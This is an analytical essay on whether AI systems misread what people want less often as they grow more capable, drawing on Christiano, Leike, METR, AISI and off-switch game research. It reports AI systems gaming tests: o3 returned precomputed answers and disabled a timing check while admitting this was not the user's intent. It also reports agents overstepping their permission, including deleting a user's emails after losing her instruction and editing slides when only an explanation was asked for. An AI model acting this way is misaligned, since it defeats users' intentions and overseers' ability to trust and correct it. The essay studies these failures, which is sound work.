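# Do AI systems misread what people want less often as they grow more capable?

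## What counts as misreading a principal, and three ways to count it

People give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, which leaves a lot unsaid. A system that is trying to help can therefore misunderstand what the person wanted and do the wrong thing. Researchers disagree about whether such mistakes become rarer as AI systems improve, partly because they count different things as misreading.

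In 2018, Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, described an assistant, A, that buys apples because it believes H likes them. H prefers oranges. Whether A was "trying to do what H wants" depends on how one reads the phrase. On the *de re* reading, it refers to the particular thing A pursued. A was trying to buy apples, which H did not want, so A was not trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading, it refers to the aim of doing whatever H wants, and A did have that aim. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, so he calls the assistant aligned.

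Christiano's definition of alignment covers the assistant's motives but not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that knew everything about H would buy the right fruit more often without being any more aligned. Christiano also expects mistaken beliefs about H to be less urgent than bad motives and to need different remedies. In a later interview with Daniel Filan, he called this property *intent alignment* and gave the example of a system without it, which wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

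An AI system's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A *misreading* occurs when the system tries to do what its principal wants but acts on a wrong belief about what that is, as when the assistant buys the apples. Christiano's remark about the fully informed assistant suggests why misreading might fade as models improve. He also extends the definition to asking questions. An aligned assistant has to guess how much the choice of fruit matters to H and how annoying a question would be, and a wrong guess can lead it to stay silent when it should have asked.

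Real misreadings have different causes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding *agents*, AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as editing files or sending email, rather than only answering in text. One developer asked whether a web page could be paginated. The agent built infinite scrolling, and the developer came back to ask how to reach the next page. The request was *underspecified*, meaning that it left out something the developer cared about, so several readings fitted it. Sometimes the principal has never thought about the missing detail and could not have supplied it. Such a want is *underdetermined*, as is any want that the available evidence does not settle. Both situations have an *error floor*, the lowest misreading rate that any system could reach with the same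 evidence and without asking.

Another developer in the same collection asked why slide 2 was "showing landscape". The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. This is *over-interpretation*, attributing to the principal a wish or goal they do not have, or a permission they did not give. The edit also fell outside the *authorization scope*, the set of actions the principal has permitted for a task, because the developer had asked only for an explanation.

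### Failures that look like misreading

A principal usually sees only the result, and other faults can produce the same result.

The simplest reason an agent fails at a request it understood is lack of skill. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked for more comprehensive tests of some code. The agent understood the request but was wrong about the code, so it wrote a test that expected the year 1961 where the code gives 1936, and the test failed.

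An agent may also understand the request and disregard it. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave OpenAI's o3 model the task of writing a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed, and disabled the step that kept the timing accurate. When METR asked o3 whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. METR contrasts this with an older system that played the video game CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of the game and so could not have known that it was exploiting a loophole. On a different task, METR added a line to the prompt telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The additions made almost no difference. Stating the user's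 wishes should correct a wrong belief about them, so this looks much more like disregard. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user intended, so misreading remains a possible explanation there.

An agent can also misread a principal by forgetting an instruction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions while it could see the whole conversation. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a summary replaced it, a step called compaction, and the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent then deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them, compared with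 2 of the 25 in which the summary had kept it.

An agent that loses an instruction during compaction does act on a wrong belief about what the user wants. Forgetting is still kept separate from misreading because the agent had read the instruction correctly and obeyed it, and being better at interpreting requests would not recover the lost text. Forgetting does not explain every failure here, since the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction.

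Wang and colleagues modelled their experiment on a real event. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email. In a post reproduced by Simon Willison (2026), she describes running to her computer to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during compaction. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that the agent "ignored her commands". Both accounts may be right about different moments, because Yue also told the agent to stop while it was deleting her email. But anyone counting incidents from the OECD entry alone would classify this one as disregard.

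Researchers who classify AI failures have the same difficulty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which classifies failures in long tasks, has one category for misinterpreting an ambiguous request and another for forgetting an explicit one such as "never modify production". Such distinctions are hard to apply. When two researchers working with Tang independently labelled 100 episodes, they agreed on the form of the failure 79% of the time and on its cause 65% of the time. METR excluded one task from its count because models kept using forbidden operations and it was unclear whether they had learned to break the rule or had lost track of it.

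Asking the model afterwards helps only a little. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models described their own rule violations in the institute's cybersecurity tests as wrong less than half the time. They often called the violations permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect genuine misunderstanding. Evaluators at the US standards agency NIST count cheating without judging what the model understood or should have understood. That is sensible for protecting a test, but it makes the figures nearly useless as a measure of misreading.

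There is no reason to expect all these faults to change together as models improve. AISI found no clear trend in attempted cheating as models became more capable, while NIST cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. A count that mixes disregard with misreading could therefore stay flat or rise even if misreading fell.

### Where Christiano and Leike part

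Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, separates capability from alignment differently. In *What is the alignment problem?* he says that a system is capable of a task if it could do what the human intended, and aligned if it does the intended task as well as it could. Every failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. The intended task includes what people ask for and the many things they leave implicit, such as not making things up.

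An example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, shows the difference. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Suppose the assistant sincerely believed the user wanted this, but would have said, if asked beforehand, that people who make this request want their files tidied and kept. Christiano would call the assistant aligned but badly mistaken. Leike would say it has an alignment problem, because it could have worked out the intended task and done it. The *Model Spec* lists misunderstanding the task under "misaligned goals", whether or not the model could have known better, and keeps "execution errors" for an assistant that understands the task but carries it out badly.

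*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex models, tries to make something like Leike's idea measurable. It defines a model as misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. This includes latent ability, such as ability that a better prompt or a little extra training would bring out. The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either correct or subtly buggy. After buggy examples, the models wrote worse code than they could have, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped slightly.

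The weak point is the condition about telling situations apart, which the researchers did not test. They assumed that they could easily train the model to detect an instruction to write correct code. They also thought Codex was better described as trying to continue a text than as trying to help anyone. If so, the result is not misreading by Christiano's definition, because Codex was not trying to serve the user.

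Under Leike's sorting, a model that deletes a user's files while tidying a desktop has a capability problem if it is too weak to understand what tidying involves, and an alignment problem if it could have understood. As models improve, the number of misunderstandings caused by incapacity could therefore fall while users lose just as many files. Christiano's distinction is steadier for tracking a trend, and the definition of misreading given above follows it by counting a misreading whether or not the system could have known better.

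Both tests are hard to run. Leike concedes that it is very hard to prove a system could do something that it does not do. A customer service representative who fails to answer a question, for example, may not know the answer or may be following the employer's orders. Christiano concedes that nobody knows quite how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system, and that "what H wants" is even more troublesome. The two tests also need different evidence. o3's ten answers of "no" provide what Leike's test needs, because they show that the model could recognise the user's intention when METR asked about it. Christiano's test depends on what the model was trying to do at the time. METR's reading of o3's written reasoning, some of which openly discussed the cheating, is better evidence of that.

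### Three meanings of "rarer"

Even with agreement on which actions are misreadings, a claim that they are becoming rarer can refer to three quantities.

One way to count misreadings is to measure the share of a fixed set of requests that a system misreads. An experimenter gives the same hundred requests to an old model and a new one and compares how many each misreads. This is the cleanest way to compare models, but the result describes only those hundred requests.

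A person who delegates a whole task will care more about the chance that it contains at least one misreading. A task usually includes many *open decisions*, choices that the instructions leave to the system and that the principal would care about, and the system can misread the principal on each one. The third measure is the total number of misreadings across all use, which depends on how many tasks people delegate and how many misreadings each task contains.

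The share on fixed requests can fall while the other two measures rise. Someone who finds that an agent handles small requests well will give it a larger job, with more open decisions and fewer pauses for correction, and the added opportunities for misreading can outweigh the improvement on each decision. The usual measure of how long a job a model can manage is its *time horizon*, the time a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The larger jobs may also be less familiar, so that each decision is harder than any in the fixed set. The chances of misreading can't simply be added up across decisions, because one wrong idea about a job's purpose can spoil twenty decisions at once and leave the next job unaffected. The total can also grow just because more people use the systems.

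The unit of counting can change a comparison considerably. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns of all kinds per user turn in code editor sessions, more than twice the 0.051 in command-line sessions. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five user turns against three and a 95th percentile of 59 against 25, so the difference would be smaller if counted per session. Their method also counts a breakdown only when the developer objects in the conversation. It misses mistakes that the developer quietly fixes or never notices, so nobody has directly measured the total.

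None of these quantities measures how much damage a misreading does. One developer had to redo some work because of the pagination mistake, but an agent with access to a company's live systems can do far more harm with a single wrong guess. AISI points out that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, and the same is true of misreading.

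### What stands in for capability

*Capability* means how well a system can perform tasks. No study measures it in general, so researchers use substitutes, which are not interchangeable.

The Codex experiment used model size to measure capability. Size is a fairly reliable measure within one family of models trained in much the same way, but it is of little use for comparing models from different companies. Tang and colleagues had to use calendar date, because most of their logs do not record which model the developer was using. Models improve over time, but developers also change their tools and the work they delegate, and the researchers acknowledge that a trend by date mixes these changes together.

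Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, though a model that cheats on a benchmark will seem more capable than it is, so AISI reviews transcripts by hand to guard against that. Some experiments instead vary reasoning effort, which is how much a model reasons before it answers. Because the model stays the same, these experiments isolate the effect of more reasoning, but they don't show how a newly trained successor would interpret the same request.

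## The argument that better models will misunderstand less

A new assistant often gets instructions wrong, while one who has worked for the same person for ten years seldom does. The experienced assistant may be no more willing to help, but has learned what that person tends to mean. It is natural to expect AI systems to improve in much the same way as they come to know more and reason better. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

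1. Working out what a principal wants is a prediction task. The system has some evidence, such as the request, the surrounding files and its general knowledge of people, and must predict which result the principal would accept.
2. More capable systems make better predictions, including predictions about people.
3. The evidence needed for a correct prediction is available to the system.
4. The system acts on its best reading of what the principal wants.
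5. The tasks stay comparable as systems improve.

If all five hold, more capable systems will misread their principals less often.

Interpreting a request seems to be a kind of prediction, so long as there is something to predict. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* opens with an early example, a command called DWIM ("Do What I Mean") on an old Symbolics computer. When a command produced an error, the user could type DWIM and the machine would guess what they had meant to do, and it was right surprisingly often.

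The other premises are empirical, although the one about acting on the best reading is partly true by definition, because misreading assumes a well-meaning system. But a well-meaning system might still fail to use all the information it has when it acts, and only observation can show whether this happens.

Even when some evidence of what people want is missing, better prediction reduces misreading until only the errors caused by the missing evidence remain. The premise that this evidence is available therefore matters mainly to the stronger claim that misreading will almost disappear. The premise that tasks stay comparable holds automatically for a fixed set of requests, but it may not hold for the jobs people delegate next year.

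### Where the argument comes from

The core of the argument is a remark in Christiano's post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) that an assistant who knew everything about its principal, H, would be "less likely to be mistaken about what H wants". That is hard to deny, but it concerns knowledge of one person. A model can become much better at mathematics, or at understanding people in general, without learning anything new about H. The remark supports the argument only where a more capable system also knows more about its principal, or infers more from what it already knows.

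Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, stated the idea more generally in a comment on the post. One common way to divide the problem of building useful AI was to define the behaviour people want and then optimise for it. Shah read Christiano as instead dividing it into motivation, which means building a system that tries to do what people want, and competence, which means making it good enough to succeed. He liked this division partly because humans seem to manage the motivation half already. He could imagine a person who wanted to help him, but not one who could work out the best behaviour for his goals. He also expected failures of competence to be milder, because a well-motivated system that lacks some competence would probably cause small problems, while optimising for a slightly wrong definition can lead to very bad outcomes.

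Shah separates motivation from competence, and misreading falls under competence. As a research priority, he hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later. Neither he nor Christiano predicted how quickly misunderstandings would become rare.

Wei Dai, who debated both of them at length, doubted that motivation and competence can be separated so neatly. Suppose somebody builds a perfect imitation of a human who wants to help H. The imitation has the right motivation, but there is no obvious way to make it more competent. It could be given a superintelligent machine to consult, but then it might carelessly ask a question that causes the machine to work against H. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation never wanted that outcome. Dai replied that the combined system was no longer trying to do what H wants, and Shah agreed that the division did not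 suit such a system. The example is far-fetched, but it exposes a weakness in the argument, which assumes that a system's motivation stays fixed as its capability rises. Making a system more capable may also change what it is trying to do.

Other writers, such as the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), treat interpreting a speaker's intentions in context as part of intelligence, rather than a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. If Pinker is right, the premise that capable systems are good at predicting people needs little evidence, because a system that kept misunderstanding people would not count as very capable.

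I don't think a definition can settle that much, and Pinker's own remarks suggest why.

When Quillette (2018) asked him about Elon Musk's distinction between narrow and general AI, he called general AI "probably an incoherent concept" and said that intelligence has to be defined relative to goals and knowledge. On that view, no single ability makes a model better at every task as it grows. A model can be excellent at proving theorems and mediocre at guessing how a particular client wants a report laid out.

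Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, reached a position like Pinker's by attacking a family of thought experiments. In one, a superintelligent machine programmed to maximise human happiness rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore saw a contradiction in a machine clever enough to be unstoppable that still believes benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He later explained that his point was about consistency. Such a machine would have to handle many subtle problems to outwit humanity, and he saw no reason to expect it to handle all of those and fail on the one about happiness.

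Loosemore also argues that a capable machine should catch its own mistakes, because it would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut some searches short. If its programmers objected to a plan, it should consider that its reasoning might be wrong. He also defends a simple safeguard, code that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had liked the idea but warned that a machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore wondered why a machine that was supposed to check before acting would rewire their brains before checking.

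A commenter replying to Loosemore in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* found a gap in this argument. A machine could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still never doubt its goal. If the goal is to make human brain chemistry match a sample from its training data, people's objections give it no reason to stop. This problem arises for a machine with a fixed goal of this kind, but not for an assistant whose goal is to do whatever H wants. Such an assistant has beliefs about what H wants, and an objection from H is evidence that those beliefs are wrong.

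### Understanding a wish without sharing it

The best-known reply to this argument is Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The victim considers whether the machine was too stupid to understand, too weak to deliver or deliberately malicious, and rejects all three explanations. Bensinger answers that the machine understood and did not care. Its goals came from whatever its programmers wrote at the start, before it was clever enough to tell them what to write.

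Bensinger may be right about the danger, but his reply does not refute the argument about misreading. He accepts that a superintelligence would understand a wish, and should even understand it better than the person who made it. He denies only that understanding the wish would motivate the system to fulfill it. Any question about misreading already assumes that motive, so he concedes one of the argument's harder premises and disputes nothing else it needs.

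That concession covers only a fully developed superintelligence, and Bensinger is much less confident about earlier systems. He suspects that the problem of meaning may be ten thousand different problems, and he points out that being a good programmer does not make someone a superb moral psychologist. A system might therefore become very good at improving software while still reading people badly. This counts against the argument, because understanding of people may not improve as fast as other abilities.

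### What GPT-4 showed about understanding

By 2023 people could compare these expectations with a working system. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful about alignment. Yudkowsky had written in an old essay that a genie told to get someone's mother out of a building might throw her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Barnett found that GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said. He did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

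Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard to get a usable account of human values out of a machine, one that people could consult about whether an outcome was good. He thought GPT-4 could already provide this, with an accuracy approaching that of an average person. He said explicitly that MIRI had never predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

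Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict something as simple as human approval. He said the hard part was getting values into a system's preferences, which he had always distinguished from getting them into its predictions. Another commenter objected that the dispute was about what happens before superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky had expected machines to grasp human concepts only slightly before they became superintelligent, or even afterwards. Barnett's footnotes offer some support for this. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Bensinger has acknowledged that neither of them predicted language ability as good as GPT-4's so early.

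The participants also disagreed about how useful this understanding was. One sceptic compared consulting GPT-4 about right and wrong to dialling a random number and asking whoever answered, and said nobody would call that progress on alignment. Another commenter objected that a stranger on the phone lacks the context of the decision, whereas a language model built into a system could share the system's whole train of thought. If so, the system would have this understanding available when it acts, as the argument requires, but it might not reliably use it. One participant thought current models did care about people's preferences, but doubted that this would last when they ran for long periods as agents.

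Hardly anyone disputed that GPT-4 understood ordinary wishes fairly well, and Bensinger accepted that this had come before AI could match humans at science in general. This is some evidence that AI systems get better at predicting people as they grow more capable, and it weakens his earlier suspicion that understanding people might lag behind other skills.

This is thin evidence for a trend, though, because Barnett drew on general experience with one model and did not count its mistakes or compare it with weaker models. He also judged the model against ordinary people's views about which outcomes are good. Almost everyone wants their mother rescued unhurt, so a model can learn that from a lot of human writing. An agent can't use the same writing to work out whether the developer who asks about pagination wants numbered pages or infinite scrolling.

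### Why a failure of competence can still matter

Dai's main objection to Christiano and Shah would still apply even if better models did misread people less. He worried that calling a problem one of competence implied it was less important, when it might be serious and might not be solved in time. These problems included helping people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. A well-meaning AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might also produce a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument while sincerely trying to help. Dai thought the risk from well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, though he admitted he wasn't sure how to argue for this.

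Shah answered that a well-motivated system should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai agreed that realising this would be easy, but thought that helping would be much harder. He also asked how a system could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what people valued. Shah compared the system to an employee who knows which decisions need a manager's approval, and suggested that people could gradually widen its responsibilities while they worked out what they wanted. Dai objected that a person can't safely judge every plan that a much more powerful system might propose, so the system would need the competence to find smaller questions that the person could judge.

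They ended with a narrower disagreement. Shah suspected that Dai was talking about making the future go well, while he was talking about getting AI systems to do what people want. He expected most of the problems Dai raised to need action by people and institutions, and was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate to solve them. Christiano conceded that it was bad to set research priorities implicitly through a definition, though he still considered motivation the most urgent part.

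Dai's objection shows why a falling rate of misreadings may be less reassuring than it sounds, though not that the rate will rise. The five premises don't determine how fast the rate falls or how much harm the remaining mistakes do. Shah's expectation that incompetence causes small problems is most plausible when someone can notice and correct a mistake. It is less plausible when the action is irreversible or the situation is too unfamiliar for the person to judge the result either.

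### What evidence each premise needs

Researchers can check whether an AI system has something to predict when it interprets a request, although no experiment can show that interpretation is a form of prediction. They can ask the people the system works for to record what they want before it starts, and then ask them again later. If the answers stay the same, there is something to predict. If the answers change with the wording of the question, deciding which outputs are misreadings becomes partly arbitrary.

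To test whether more capable models better predict what people want, researchers would need to give weaker and stronger models the same requests and score them against what the people making the requests meant. Some of those people should want something unusual, because otherwise a model could score well just by predicting what most people want, which is roughly the ability Barnett observed in GPT-4.

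Researchers can test whether a model has the evidence it needs by adding or removing details and measuring how the error rate changes. They can also give the same material to people who know the principal well. If a stronger model does no better than a weaker one until it receives a missing detail, the problem was a lack of evidence rather than capability.

Researchers can test whether a system acts on its best reading of its principal's wishes by asking it what the principal wants and comparing the answer with what it does, as METR did with o3. A mismatch could mean that the system disregarded the principal or that it failed to use what it knew.

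Testing the premise that tasks stay comparable requires several years of records of the work people actually delegate, including how long the jobs are, how many decisions they leave open and how often the user steps in.

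## Wants that the evidence leaves open

The argument that better models misunderstand people less assumes that the system has the evidence it needs. That assumption can fail in three ways. The person may have a *hidden want*, a definite want that the available evidence does not reveal. The system may see everything the person does, yet the behaviour could fit several wants, depending on which mistakes the person is making. Or the want may be *unformed*, because the person has not yet decided what they would like.

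### Hidden wants

A manager sends an assistant a document with the message "clean up the report". Suppose that 60% of the people who would send this message with this document want it shortened, 30% want the typos fixed and 10% want it redesigned. If the assistant doesn't ask, it does best by shortening the report, and it will still be wrong 40% of the time, which is the error floor for this request.

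An assistant that always fixes typos is wrong 70% of the time, and one that chooses each interpretation as often as people intend it is wrong 54% of the time. Better interpretation can lower the error rate to 40% but no further, because the assistant can't determine which kind of manager wrote a message, even with another hour of reasoning about it.

More evidence about the manager does lower the minimum error rate. Suppose the assistant can look up the page limit set by the committee that will receive the report, and the report exceeds that limit in 90% of the cases where the manager wants it shortened and in 20% of the others. If the report is over the limit, the chance that she wants it shortened rises to 87%. If it is within the limit, the best guess is that she wants typos fixed, which is right 63% of the time. Overall, the error rate falls from 40% to 22%.

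Missing evidence is often hard to distinguish from evidence that a system has overlooked. If the page limit was printed on the cover all along, the floor was never 40%, and a more capable model that noticed the limit would appear to go below that floor. Greater capability can therefore reduce misreadings that seem unavoidable with a weaker model. But some facts are in neither the request nor the files. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test built on such facts. An agent has to plan from a brief and a set of records, but a human operator's notes for the day contain information that the agent can get only by asking.

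### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant can get below the error floor by asking the manager, but this takes up the manager's time. If the best guess has a chance *p* of being wrong and an error causes a loss of *C*, the average loss from guessing is *p* × *C*. The loss from asking is *c*, assuming that the answer settles the matter. The assistant should therefore ask when *p* × *C* is greater than *c*.

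Suppose an error wastes 50 minutes and a question takes 2. At a 40% chance of error, guessing wastes 20 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. At 3%, it wastes 1.5 minutes, so the assistant should guess. At 4%, guessing and asking take the same time on average.

An assistant that follows this rule perfectly will still misread people. Over 1,000 requests with a 3% chance of error each, it makes about 30 mistakes, which waste 1,500 minutes. Asking every time would have prevented them but taken 2,000 minutes.

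*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this reasoning to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues apply it to language model agents in *Value of Information* (2026). They object to the simpler method of asking whenever confidence drops below a fixed threshold, because the same doubt matters more when more is at stake. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, their rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

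People sometimes give wrong answers, and *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that adapt to their users, counts this among the downsides of asking. If the manager's answer is wrong one time in ten and the assistant always follows it, asking can reduce the risk of a mistake only to 10%. With the figures above, the break-even point rises from 4% to 14%. An assistant can do better by weighing the answer against what it already knew.

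Some questions also clear up a lot of uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do. *From Questions to Decisions* deals with this by turning each decision into an optimisation problem. A solver calculates the value of a hidden fact as the loss that can arise if the agent never learns it. A good agent doesn't ask about hidden facts that leave the best plan unchanged.

Whether the user can correct a mistake also matters. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes actions that end the task from those the user can still correct, because a correctable mistake usually does less harm. Experiments are needed to show how closely real systems follow any of these rules.

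### Why a confident system has less reason to defer

The same calculation determines whether a system should let a person overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot designed to do what is best for a human but uncertain what that is. The robot can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or reject it.

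Suppose a robot could shorten the manager's report, which would save her 50 minutes if she wanted it shortened and waste 50 if she didn't. If the robot is 60% sure she wants this, acting at once saves her 10 minutes on average. If it waits for her decision, and she always decides correctly, she allows the 60% of cases that help and blocks the rest, which saves her 30 minutes on average. Waiting therefore saves 20 minutes more than acting at once, but only 1.5 minutes more if the robot is 97% sure. The rule for asking gives the same figures, because in both cases the benefit is the chance of error multiplied by the time an error would waste.

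If the human always decides correctly and the delay does no harm, the robot never has a reason to bypass her. Its incentive to wait falls to zero when it is completely certain, but no lower. But if the manager decides wrongly one time in ten, the robot that is 60% sure still gains 15 minutes by waiting, while the one that is 97% sure loses 3.5 minutes. In this example, the robot should wait only when it is more likely to be wrong than she is.

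Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model the human more realistically, as someone who errs mostly when little is at stake, and reach a similar result. The robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions track her interests. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has information about what it is supposed to do and the child does not, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of robot belief and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

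This loss of deference is a problem only if the certainty is unwarranted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who knows how preferences vary across customers, and whose robot gets one noisy signal from each customer. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what a correct calculation from that evidence would give. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, while an underconfident one keeps waiting when it could be useful. Excess caution loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from.

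For the request to clean up the report, the evidence justifies 60% confidence that the person wants it shortened. A system that was 97% confident would expect to lose only 1.5 minutes on average by guessing, so it would not ask, but the real expected loss is 20 minutes. A more capable system is justified in asking less often only if it has found more evidence or made better use of the evidence it had. If its confidence grows faster than its accuracy, it will misread requests that a less confident system would have clarified by asking.

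The game leaves out some of what a capable system could do, because the robot can learn the human's wishes only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

### Behaviour that fits more than one want

An assistant that has seen everything a manager has ever written, and can predict exactly what she will write next, might still not know what she wants. Suppose her reports always run to thirty pages. She may like them thorough, or she may prefer ten pages but never find the time to cut. If she asks for a draft "like my usual ones", the assistant has to decide which length she wants, and it couldn't find out by reading another hundred of her old reports.

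*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer what someone wants from their behaviour by recovering a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible and described all the reward functions that would make it so. There are always several. One, for instance, assigns zero to every action, which makes any behaviour as good as any other.

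More varied evidence can reduce this ambiguity when the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that if a person tends to choose better actions, but with a known kind of randomness, an observer can identify the person's reward function by watching them in sufficiently different environments, or when they give different weight to the future.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, don't assume that the observer knows how a person's wants produce their behaviour. They describe a person with two unknowns, a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.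 The observer then has to work out which planner and reward function produced this behaviour.

Without further assumptions, a person's behaviour rules out no reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour. If a system has to act without knowing the person's reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function will be at least half of the greatest possible loss.

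Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit the behaviour perfectly:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do in each situation, and always picks the most valuable action.
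- The person values avoiding exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

Each of these three explanations consists of the person's behaviour plus a few lines of code. Any correct explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much simpler, and a preference for simplicity can't rule these three out. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every sensible explanation has an opposite of about equal complexity, in which the person has the opposite wants and acts against them. Both proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

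The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It argues that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a complete explanation would have to include the size of each effect. The conjecture matters less than it may seem, because the opposite explanation already prevents us from using simplicity to identify what the person wants.

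Two explanations that predict the manager equally well can lead an assistant to do opposite things, because the assistant acts on the wants in its explanation and tries to correct the mistakes. The same trick works on any theory, but it does no harm in physics. A physicist could reverse a law and reverse the starting conditions to cancel it out, and the two theories would be equally good for building a bridge because they always make the same predictions.

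In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to produce any reasonable account of what that person wants, and he considers this problem wide open. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, but argues that an assistant that only predicts a person can only imitate them. To do better, it needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and he doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

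Christiano accepts that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple account of their mistakes is about right. He thinks the approach can work for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Most requests to today's assistants are probably more like driving. A manager who asks for fewer typos, for example, is unlikely to be wrong about wanting that. The problem becomes more serious when people hand over work for which their past choices are a poor guide to what they want.

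### Wants that people form as they answer

Sometimes the manager herself couldn't say how long the report should be. She might answer "ten pages" if the assistant asked, but still prefer the longer version if it showed her two drafts.

Psychologists have studied this kind of inconsistency since the 1960s, often with gambles. For *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic ran an experiment in the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and players who bought their own chips. Players first chose between two bets. In one pair, the safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Later, players saw each bet alone and named the price they would sell it for, under rules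 that made an honest price the best strategy.

The analysis covers 53 completed games by 44 people. In 484 pairs of favourable bets, players chose the safer bet 229 times. In 185 of those cases (81%), they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 10% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

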